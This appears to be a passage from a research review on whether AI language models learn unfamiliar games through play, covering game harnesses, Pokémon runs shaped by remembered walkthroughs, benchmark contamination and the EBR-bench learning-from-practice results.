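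The log helped most in games where a single board doesn't reveal the rules. In cd82, the paint game, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules of m0r0 as a program, added a variable when a later level introduced switches, and used the program to search for routes of more than 50 moves.

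Fable 5 went further in s5i5, the game with rotating mechanisms, by writing a simulator of the game. It replayed its logged actions in the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and revised the rule when they differed. A good player goes through the same cycle of prediction and correction, but Fable 5 did so using evidence it already had, without taking new actions.

The instructions for PRO-LONG are about 30 lines long. WorldModeler, another harness, has a prompt of around 600 lines that requires the model to write and update a simulator. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with WorldModeler, slightly higher than with PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Most of the benefit therefore did not require detailed instructions on how to model a game.

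Chance also had a large effect. When Fox and colleagues counted only the best of GPT-5.5's five runs on each game, its score rose from 41.2% to 60.1%. With only one run in each of two harnesses, chance alone could easily produce a difference between them.

Fox and colleagues found a similar benefit in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each model played the same dungeon five times in a row. With the log, GPT-5.6's best attempt averaged 24.5% on a progress scale, compared with 13.5% without it. Both versions had five attempts, so the gap doesn't come from taking the best of several tries. However, NetHack isn't an unfamiliar game, and the model received its screen as text.

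Small models can use code in unknown games too. The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition on the data science contest site Kaggle. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. According to ARC Prize, the model plays in a live Python session, where it can look at the board as a picture, as a text grid or one region at a time. It writes code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.

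The Duck deletes its oldest messages to make room, which OpenAI found very harmful to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Python session may compensate, because variables and functions normally remain there after the messages that created them are deleted.

Tufa Labs found that the model did worse with tools its engineers had made by hand than when it improvised. Similarly, the third-placed system had its best run with all its extra features switched off, including the ability to generate several possible actions and choose between them. These are competitors' reports about their own systems, so they're weaker evidence than the PRO-LONG experiments.

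### When a self-written tool counts as learning

*Prime Agent* (2026) defines self-improvement as using evidence from a run to make lasting changes to the harness that affect later behavior, while the weights stay fixed. By this definition, saving a program counts as self-improvement as much as saving a written note does. That seems right, because a player that stores a rule about mirrors in a function has learned the same thing as one that writes it in a sentence, and is more likely to apply it consistently.

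A tool that a model writes for itself usually combines knowledge from training with knowledge from the game. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 used a search method that is standard in programming, but the method requires the rules of the game, which the model had to find by playing. Similarly, a person who uses algebra to solve a new puzzle has still learned how the puzzle works. But a model that writes a table of Pokémon's type advantages before its first battle has only copied something it already knew.

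How to interpret an improvement also depends on which model did the reflecting. In Continual Harness, the Refiner is the same model as the player, so its corrections count as the model's own. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, o3 wrote the lessons for every other model, so GPT-4o's improvement doesn't show that it could learn from its own mistakes.

Running code can also let a model open the game's source files, and then it doesn't have to discover anything. Karten and colleagues kept those files away from the model and ran its code in isolation. ARC Prize let Astra play in PRO-LONG and found no evidence that it tried to break out of its sandbox. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Each new program dealt with a part of the rules that the earlier ones left out.

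Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results like this as the joint performance of the model and its tools. These results can show that a model learned a game, but it would be unfair to compare the model's efficiency with people's.

PRO-LONG's programs also read each board as an exact grid of text, an advantage they would lose in most video games. Given only a screenshot, a program would first have to find the objects among the pixels. The programs in Tong and Zhang's benchmark lost most of their score at that step.

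## Telling learning from remembered walkthroughs

Useful notes don't prove that a model learned from the game, because it may have already known the same facts from training. A vision-only harness doesn't rule this out, since it controls only what the model sees during play. Hu's run of Pokémon FireRed with Claude Fable 5 on July 13, 2026, shows how easily learning and recall can be confused.

### Oak's Parcel, 141 turns early

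At turn 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It planned to go north to Viridian City after the battle, get "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game had shown none of this yet. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn, and the shop clerk handed over the parcel at turn 219.

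Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that the model won the first gym badge at turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached Route 3 when the run ended at turn 2,000. The logs contain many signs of recall, which make these results less impressive than they look on their own. Hu used a Chinese fan translation, yet the model's notes and reasoning contain the name "Viridian" 304 times, and it could only have matched that name to the Chinese one from memory. On Route 3, it recognised an ordinary trainer by his remark about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used.

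A note written before the event it describes must come from memory or a guess, but one written afterwards could come from memory or play. Early in the run, for example, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, found a gap and noted that the player can cross ledges only downwards. It may have learned this by walking into the ledge, but guides to Pokémon also explain it. The logs therefore show that the model remembered at least some of the game, but not how much of the rest it learned.

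### Why an instruction doesn't remove what a model knows

Hu had tried to prevent this by telling the model to trust only the screen and its notes. In a sense, Fable 5 obeyed, because it treated its memories as predictions and waited for the screen to confirm them. Hu points out that the rule could not be much stricter, because a player needs prior knowledge even to recognise a text box or a health bar.

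*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions outside games. It asked nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 1, 2023. Some of the events fell within the period covered by the models' training data, and others came later. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance between them. The figure was 91% for business questions and 33% for geopolitics, a difference that Li and colleagues attribute to the heavy news coverage of events such as elections. People have been writing guides to FireRed for more than twenty years, so telling a model to ignore what it learned about the game may be especially ineffective.

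To check whether the later events were just harder to predict, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data didn't. The two were about equally good at forecasting events that neither could know about, so knowledge of the period is the more likely explanation for the gap.

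The leak also rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. About 98% of the reasoning they wrote under the instruction contained no reference to later facts, but the gap remained. The gap was larger for models trained to reason, although their reasoning contained slightly fewer such references. The absence of walkthrough references in a log is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using a walkthrough.

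Asking the model whether it knows a game doesn't settle the matter either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of a product or organisation. In a test of two of the models, neither claimed to know a real item in any of 96 questions. Yet in a separate experiment, the models rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names. The effect is small, and part of it may come from how the names sound, but together the results show that a model can deny knowing something that still affects its answers.

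Instructions can make a model rely less on what it remembers about a game, but they don't remove the memory. During the first Pokémon Blue run, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, an item that exists in FireRed but not in Blue. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model was told in the second run to act as a player new to the game, which seems to have prevented some mistakes of this kind. The instruction may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge that would have helped.

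Examples may work better than instructions when a model's memory conflicts with the screen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models pictures that contradicted patterns learned in training. Adding a few worked examples improved accuracy by 9.7% to 30.3% across five model families, but helped little when a model couldn't see the relevant detail. In a game with an altered map, the first few surprises might serve as such examples and teach the model to rely on the screen, though it would still know the unaltered parts of the game.

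Removing a model's prior knowledge requires training a different model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events in the training data with placeholders, then trains a model from scratch. People who test commercial models can't retrain them, so they have to change the game instead.

### Crystal, Sapphire and Kimi K3

Hu's first comparison kept Fable 5 and the harness but switched the game to Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. In 763 turns, the model never got across Route 29, the first road in the game. It started the game from the beginning three times, keeping its notes. It correctly worked out that the ledges were one-way, searched for gaps and recorded each failure. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278.

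Hu concludes that Fable 5 remembers FireRed's region almost line by line but Crystal's only roughly. That is plausible, but the model got stuck too early in Crystal to show what else it remembered about the game. Hu also rules out vision as the cause because the same model played both games. But Crystal's smaller screen and simpler graphics may have made its ledges harder for the model to see.

On August 7, Fable 5 played Sapphire, which is set in a third region. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that it won its first badge at about turn 1,110 and reached the second gym leader by turn 2,000. Again it wrote down events before they happened, including a robbery, a letter to deliver and a boat trip. Its notes called the game Ruby throughout, and it never used the screen to find out which game it was playing. Ruby and Sapphire tell nearly the same story with different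 villains, and the model wrote "Team Aqua/Magma" to cover both.

The Sapphire run was faster than the FireRed run, but Hu changed the harness between them. The new instructions let the model choose the layout of its notes and no longer advised it to send only one to five presses at a time. The model sent an average of 4.26 presses per turn, up from 3.34. Hu credits these changes for most of the improvement, so we can't tell from the two runs whether Fable 5 remembers one region better than the other.

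Kimi K3 seems to know less about FireRed than Fable 5 does. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that the model expected the clerk to hand over the parcel but didn't know whether the professor's laboratory was to the north or the south. Hu calls its knowledge "outline-level" and Fable 5's "script-level", and suggests that map memory had a major effect on how far each model got. But Kimi K3 also wasted hundreds of turns on the parcel errand because it forgot it had finished it, and it may have been worse at reading the screen, so comparing the two models can't isolate what each already knew about the game.

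### A Pokémon game without a guide

Hu tested the same model on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026, about Team Rocket, for which it had almost certainly read no guide. The table compares this run with the FireRed and Sapphire runs. All three lasted 2,000 turns and used Chinese versions of the games.

| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | First badge, at the second gym leader | Middle of the first mission |
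| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | Not given | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 7 h 11 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | About 687,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | Not given | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | Not given | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | Not given | 11% |
| Rewrites of the notes | 68 | 61 | 66 |

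Fable 5 got about a third as far in the Team Rocket game as in FireRed, measured by how long a person would take to get there, and it wrote 80% more text. It updated its notes about as often in both games, and the screen rarely stayed unchanged for long, so it doesn't seem to have stopped trying or malfunctioned. The obvious explanation is that it no longer had a remembered route to follow.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which *The Brave Wanderer* acknowledges. Hu ran each game once. The Team Rocket game starts in a maze-like warehouse, which is harder to get through than the small town at the start of FireRed. Measuring progress in human playing time should correct for this, but Hu estimated those times instead of having people play both openings. Hu also puts progress at 10% of FireRed and 1% of the Team Rocket game, which exaggerates the difference because the second game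 is much longer.

The harness couldn't detect collisions, so the count of "blocked" measures how often the model used the word, which tends to rise when the model writes more. The count was 3.4 times as high in the Team Rocket run as in the FireRed run, but the rate per thousand output tokens was only about 1.9 times as high (0.98 compared with 0.51). Records of repeated dialogue rose 5.7-fold in total and about threefold per token, and they include a few occasions when the model talked to someone again on purpose.

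The harness may also have differed. Hu says it was the same, but the Team Rocket run came after the changes made for Sapphire, and Hu's account doesn't mention undoing them. If the run used the newer instructions, Sapphire is the better comparison. The extra output then shrinks from 80% to about 34%, and the extra cost from 54% to 21%, but the gap in progress grows because Fable 5 got further in Sapphire than in FireRed.

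The Chinese text probably made every run somewhat harder. It can't easily explain why the model did well in two games and badly in the other two, though translation quality may vary between games.

Together, the runs make it likely that remembered walkthroughs account for much of Fable 5's speed in official Pokémon games, but they don't support a precise figure. Hu attributes half of the model's fluency in FireRed to guides. Measuring that share would require comparing FireRed with an equally difficult game that differed only in what the model knew about it.

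### What Fable 5 learned in the Team Rocket game

The model did learn some things during the run. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It wrote down that it could surf on light blue water but not dark blue water. It also noticed that the game ignored buttons pressed during scene changes, and that when a character kept repeating the same line, it usually meant the story wouldn't let the model continue there. It kept lists of dead ends and of people to talk to.

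Much of this built on the model's existing knowledge of Pokémon, such as how battles work and why training helps. It even recalled that the warehouse in FireRed has doors with passwords. But it had to get the details from the new game, and it used them later with the same weights, so this counts as learning. Most of the lessons were small, local rules.

The model was much worse at learning the layout. At turn 456 it stood in front of a red-roofed building, called it "PokeCenter-like" and walked on. At turn 1,570, someone gave it a task involving a chef in that Pokémon Center. It didn't connect the task with the building it had seen, went back to the base where it had started, and was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was at turn 1,968. Near the end it invented a shorthand for drawing maps in text, with arrows for the floor panels that moved it between rooms.

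Hu concludes that the bottleneck is turning pictures into a map. The Pokémon Center example suggests a simpler problem, at least in this case. The model had seen the building and correctly guessed what it was, but more than 1,100 turns later it no longer had a usable record of the building's location, which a one-line note might have provided.

### Making a game that the model can't know

Keeping a game's title secret, as VideoGameBench does, doesn't help if the training data includes a guide. Disguising a known game may not help much either. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gave models tic-tac-toe in text, without naming it and with B and W in place of X and O. The models played about as well as they did without the disguise, and often recognized the game from its rules. A version of FireRed with new graphics would probably have the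 same weakness, because models could recognize it from the order of events.

Hu proposed shuffling the map of the official FireRed as a better test. The graphics, menus and battles would stay the same, but the roads would lead to different places, so remembering the route would become a handicap. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the Team Rocket game. A shuffled map could still be harder than the original, so the test would need several shuffles and, ideally, people new to FireRed playing both versions for comparison. If the model slowed down much more than they did on the shuffled maps, its memory of the original map would be the likely reason. Hu announced this as the next experiment, but no results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

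Changing the rules tests whether a model can abandon a prior assumption. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has 20 types of game with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. A model that relies on ordinary assumptions about offices will do badly until it notices the feedback. The benchmark uses text, so it doesn't test whether a model can notice such feedback on a screen.

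Several benchmarks from 2026 use images. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve new 3D and side-scrolling games and searched the web to make sure the games' names and rules weren't already there. They then showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and explain how it worked.

| Benchmark | Games the model recognised | Games whose mechanics it described |
|---|---|---|
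| BALROG | 66.7% | 100% |
| LMGAME-BENCH | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 0% | 50% |

A model can guess many of a new game's rules from other games, so the last figure doesn't mean that the model had memorised half of the new games. For example, a picture of an obstacle course suggests that the player should reach the other end, whoever made the course. These games are therefore unfamiliar only in the weakest sense.

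The models received images and replied with keyboard and mouse actions while the game was paused. In single-player games, the best first-attempt scores were uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 activated 84% of the hidden triggers in an exploration game, and GPT-5.5 completed 72% of the tasks in an escape puzzle. But no model averaged more than 20% of the way through a 3D obstacle course, or delivered more than about 25% of the target in an order-filling game. So the models could play new games from images to some extent without a guide. The tests predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better.

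Lin and colleagues also changed the rules of a game after models had practised it. In *LastStand*, the player has to stay on a platform while its tiles fall away one at a time. Each model wrote advice for itself during practice, which Lin and colleagues then tested in a version where groups of connected tiles fell together. All the models' advice had helped in the original game, but in the changed version it reduced survival time by 72% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for Opus 4.7, compared with playing without advice. GPT-5.5 survived 79% longer with its advice. The Opus models' advice was to stand still unless their tile turned red, while GPT-5.5's was to move briefly and then look again.

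*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery more directly. An agent explores a web game using only actions and screenshots, then writes a list of its rules and builds a working copy. The test uses 25 games, each at five levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% overall, while the other five models scored between 4.0% and 43.0%. Requiring a rule list makes it harder to pass by luck than in a test that counts only wins. But the overall score also depends on the agent's skill at programming and at reproducing the graphics. A model could also fill gaps in its observations with knowledge of similar web games.

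A benchmark's description doesn't establish that its games are new to a model. Tong and Zhang, for example, describe the task in PlayScriptBench as writing a program for an "unfamiliar" game, but the games include Tetris and Pac-Man, and the model receives the rules. A recognition test like the one in OmniGameArena takes little effort and would detect familiar games like these.

### Whether laboratories trained for these games

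A company could also train a model specifically on Pokémon, or on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Some people suspect this has happened with Pokémon, but there is little evidence. Claude has played the game on a public livestream since early 2025, which gives Anthropic a reason to want good results. An early blog post about the stream says Claude 3.7 Sonnet was never explicitly trained to play Pokémon, but the post's author doesn't speak for Anthropic, and the claim doesn't cover later models.

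After Fable 5 finished FireRed, Karten (2026), who had worked on the PokéAgent Challenge, wrote that his team had already trained a small Qwen model to play games from vision alone. He welcomed Anthropic's result as "a scaled up version". He seems to think Anthropic trained Fable 5 in a similar way, but this is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic has published too little about the run for anyone to check it.

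Ordinary training data could explain Fable 5's knowledge just as well, since the web has many guides to FireRed. Hu suggests giving several companies' models the same quiz on obscure facts about the game. If all the large models did well, public guides and model size would be the likely explanation. If only one did, special training would become more plausible, though that company might just have collected more gaming websites. Giving such a quiz before a run would also show what a model knows about a game without waiting for it to get stuck.

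In the Team Rocket run, Fable 5 handled the menus and battles well and won its rematch, and training on other Pokémon games could have helped it do so. The run shows only that such training, if it took place, wasn't enough to make the model good at finding its way. Hu goes too far in arguing that the run shows that any special training doesn't transfer to a new game.

The evidence is firmer for earlier ARC benchmarks, which, like ARC-AGI-3, use numbers to stand for colours. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt named neither the benchmark nor the colours. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation takes this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in training, whether intentionally or not. The foundation also describes how a company could go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve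 them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Keeping the test puzzles private gives little protection if the training set contains very similar ones.

The foundation's policy for ARC-AGI-3 distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system for particular public games, and domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on many imitations. The official leaderboard is supposed to include only systems that nobody has prepared in either way.

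The foundation can enforce part of this because it chooses the harness for its official runs and can keep out instructions written for these games. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and its policy is to discount targeted preparation only "to the extent possible". It isn't publicly known whether GPT-6 Astra or the other models with near-perfect scores trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 games.

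### When earlier training counts against a model

A model trained on a game's walkthrough doesn't need to work out the solution. Training on other games can instead teach it useful habits, such as testing one button at a time or checking whether a door has opened. A person who has played many games also learns a new one faster, and we still count that as learning. The reinforcement learning results in LMGAME-BENCH suggest that models can carry over some skill from one game to another.

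Training on thousands of imitations of one benchmark is harder to classify. Suppose a player starts with $N$ equally likely ideas about how a game works, and each experiment rules out half of them. It needs about

$$\log_2 N$$

experiments to find the right one. With 1,024 possibilities, that takes ten. If training on similar games has already narrowed the possibilities to 16, it takes four. Both players learn the rule by experimenting, but the second needs fewer than half as many actions because its training covered part of the work.

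A high score from a model trained on similar games would still show that it can learn a new game of that type with fixed weights, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could learn a different type as quickly. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore still evidence of learning even if OpenAI trained it on similar games, but the comparison with people, who had no such practice, would be less fair.

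Broad experience with games doesn't guarantee success in new ones. OmniGameArena also tested NitroGen, a specialised model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It averaged no more than 12% in any of the seven single-player games, and zero in one of them. NitroGen learned by imitating players and doesn't reason in words as a frontier model does, so a frontier model might benefit more from the same experience. Testing models on new games by designers who work under different constraints from those of any known benchmark would show whether this is true.

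## Does play improve with practice?

Most of the results so far come from a single attempt at each game, so they can't show whether a model improves when it plays the same game again. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got through the Cinnabar mansion in Pokémon Red but apparently never understood it, so it might have needed just as long on a second visit.

### What a learning curve would look like

Suppose a model plays the same game several times and keeps its notes between attempts. Its expected score on attempt $k$ is

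$$S_k = f(\theta, N_{k-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N_{k-1}$ for the notes and summaries left over from earlier attempts. Since the weights are fixed, the expected score should fall back to $S_1$ if the experimenter deletes the notes. The gain from practice is $S_k - S_1$, the height of the learning curve above its starting point.

If an older model scores 3, 6, 8 and 9 on four attempts and a newer one scores 10 every time, the newer model plays better, but only the older one improves with practice. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models went within months from barely winning the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Those figures compare different models, so they mostly show a rise in $S_1$ rather than learning from practice.

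A real learning curve would also be uneven. A player that tries a new strategy on its fourth attempt may score lower than on its third and still learn something useful. The experimenter therefore has to state in advance which attempts count and repeat the whole series several times to average out luck.

### Thirty playthroughs of an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. The game is *Earthborne Rangers*, in which a player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch chose it because models were unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision can't explain a low score.

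EBR-bench gives the model the rulebook, a map and a way to look up cards, so the model doesn't have to discover the rules. It acts through text commands. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of what makes a video game hard, but unlike ARC-AGI-3's short games, it tests whether a player who knows the rules gets better at using them over many hours. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the opening section once, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

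The models played a section of a game in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. They played it 10 or 30 times, were encouraged to take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

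Much of the problem was a mechanic called fatigue. The player has a deck of 24 cards. Animals and obstacles that the player hasn't dealt with move cards from the deck to a fatigue pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. If a player loses $f$ cards a round to fatigue and draws one more, a day lasts about

$$\frac{24}{1+f}$$

rounds, which matches Epoch's figures.

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
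|---|---|---|
| Experienced human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models had about half as much time as the human because they pursued objectives without dealing with whatever was wearing them down. They lost cards to this same mistake in game after game, so they had plenty of chances to detect it.

The models also experimented very little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse count gives 32 types of deck (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles). Yet each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and one model never used any other. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. This narrow choice of decks makes it unlikely that the curves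 are flat because the models were giving up points to explore. In playthroughs 21 to 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped practising and ended each game as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

### Handing over the lessons

A model may fail to improve because it can't work out the right lessons or because it can't apply them. To separate the two, Epoch gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. Epoch called this modest for what was essentially an answer key and suggested that applying the lessons was a large part of the difficulty.

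Epoch later wrote a better guide, which recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow in the game. The gain was larger with this guide, so the first guide had partly limited the earlier gain. The models could follow concrete instructions better than general advice, so their own notes would have to be equally concrete to help much.

Epoch had other reservations about the July result. It said it might have missed a simple way to get better play, although using code execution, Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference in informal tests. The human standard came from one player's recollection of a recent game. Each model had played only one to three series of games, and Epoch thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5.

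The memory settings had a large effect on scores, but in opposite directions for two models. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens rather than at about 880,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. Both differences are about as large as the effect of the first strategy guide.

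Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch hired, praised the game but thought the set-up didn't bring out the models' full ability to learn. It found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to know whether a model does this without being told. That seems the right choice for measuring learning, since deciding when to reorganise the notes is part of learning the game.

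### Newer models do improve

In late July, Epoch introduced a stricter measure. Each model plays one series of ten games in which the last two count, and a separate series of only two games in which it has to score well at once. The learning score is

$$L = B_{10} - B_2,$$

where $B$ is the better of the two games that count, averaged over several series. Taking the better of two games flatters a player somewhat, but it does so in both series, so most of the effect cancels out. For the models of that summer, $L$ was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. The July finding therefore held up under a better test.

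By October it no longer described the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one of Epoch's settings, and other frontier models gained two to three. Epoch now runs five series per experiment in place of ten, so the smaller gains are uncertain. If scores vary from series to series by two objectives (one standard deviation), the standard error of $L$ is

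$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.3$$

objectives. A gain of five would then be very unlikely to come from chance, while a gain of two might.

In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou writes that three models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs: Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ou leaves out Opus 5.5, perhaps because its large gain appeared in only one setting.

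Epoch compared the models with 13 paid volunteers who played in similar conditions. They used much the same text interface and reference material, had up to ten playthroughs, and could earn a bonus for a high score. People can't forget the game and learn it again in a second series, so Epoch measures improvement by subtracting each person's result in the first two games from their result in the last two. People who know that their early games don't count may not try hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement and the gap between them and the models. Epoch found no sign of this in the records of play.

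A high score is different from a high learning score, as GPT-6 Astra showed in September. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile page for one of the benchmark's researchers, says that Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets players bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without recognizing how strong it was, but the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card, and several other models did about as well without it.

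Astra may have discovered the trick by playing or by reading the card's text carefully before its first game, and the perfect scores are consistent with both. If it found the trick by reading, it understood the game exceptionally well but learned little from practice.

### Retrying after watching a failure

EBR-bench measures practice without a screen to read. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GameVerse*, tested something closer to ordinary video games in March, with screenshots and no hidden game data. Their 15 games range from tic-tac-toe and *Angry Birds* to *Civilization VI* and *Red Dead Redemption 2*. A retry works like this:

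1. The model plays and fails, and the harness records what was on the screen.
2. The system finds an expert's walkthrough video online.
3. The model compares the two recordings and writes down what it did wrong and what the expert did differently.
4. The harness adds this text to the model's instructions, and the model tries again with the same weights.

The table shows GameVerse's published scores, averaged over all 15 games, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

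| Player | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 24.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.9 | 32.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 36.8 | 6.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 4.5 |
| Human novices | 69.0 | 89.4 | 20.4 |

Every model improved, but people new to the games improved at least three times as much, even though they started with far higher scores and had less room to improve. The table only loosely supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models benefit more, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least and the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B gained four times as much. In addition, nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain came from one game, Snake, where its score rose from 24.2 to 68.4 but varied widely between runs.

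These gains don't measure learning from play alone, because the walkthrough video also shows the model how to win. A smaller test separated the effects of play and video in tic-tac-toe, *Angry Birds* and *Plants vs. Zombies*. In that test, the model chose named actions, such as a position on the board, instead of using raw mouse and keyboard input.

| What the model reviewed | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
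|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| Its own failure | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| The expert's video | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Both | 65.5 | 76.7 |
| Both, with the other model's written lessons | 59.1 | 72.6 |

Qwen3-VL-32B gained 11 points from watching its own failures, the clearest sign in GameVerse of learning from play. GPT-4o-mini gained only 5 points that way and did much better with the expert's video. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini scored 13.5 points higher with Qwen's lessons than with no lessons, though its own lessons helped more. This qualifies the team's claim that Qwen's lessons did not help GPT-4o-mini.

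Models benefit less from a lesson when they can't reliably carry it out. In *Angry Birds*, for example, a model may learn that it should hit the central pillar but still miss it. In four games that allowed both kinds of control, models gained about 8.7 points from reviewing the videos when they could name an action, but only about 3.75 when they had to produce the clicks and key presses. Across the whole benchmark, gains were also smaller in games that ran in real time.

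GameVerse is limited evidence about unfamiliar games. Its games are famous, so a lesson such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048 may come from the model's training as much as from the video. All seven models it tested are well behind those of late 2026. The models had only a first attempt and one retry, so the results can't show whether more attempts would have helped further.

### The argument that models can't accumulate knowledge

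The games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues make the strongest general case against learning through play, in a paper summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. According to this summary, reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of plays, and even a change of colours on the screen can make the trained system fail. Planning programs like those for chess need a fast simulation of the game, which most video games don't offer. Language models play unfamiliar games poorly and depend on game-specific harnesses for familiar ones, because they were trained on text rather than on sequences of game states and actions.

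Togelius and colleagues propose that a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. They argue that language models can't meet this standard because they "lack the mechanisms to accumulate and refine knowledge over extended interaction". Meeting it would probably require new architectures.

Several results from the second half of 2026 contradict some of these claims. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where only its visible replies and notes could carry rules from one level to the next. That score is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models do badly at unfamiliar games in general. Fable 5's FireRed run is evidence against the point about harnesses, though only for a game already familiar to the model.

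EBR-bench is the most direct test of the claim about accumulating knowledge. Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, the span Togelius and colleagues have in mind. The best models now improve almost as much as people over that span, using notes and compaction rather than a new architecture. The July results fit Togelius and colleagues' argument well, so it may have fairly described the models it was written about.

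Nobody has published a comparable learning curve for a current frontier model playing an unfamiliar video game from screenshots over tens of hours. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Fable 5 never got past the first road in Pokémon Crystal, even after restarting with its notes. Trouble reading the screen and navigating may keep a model from learning lessons it could have used.

### Notes or new weights

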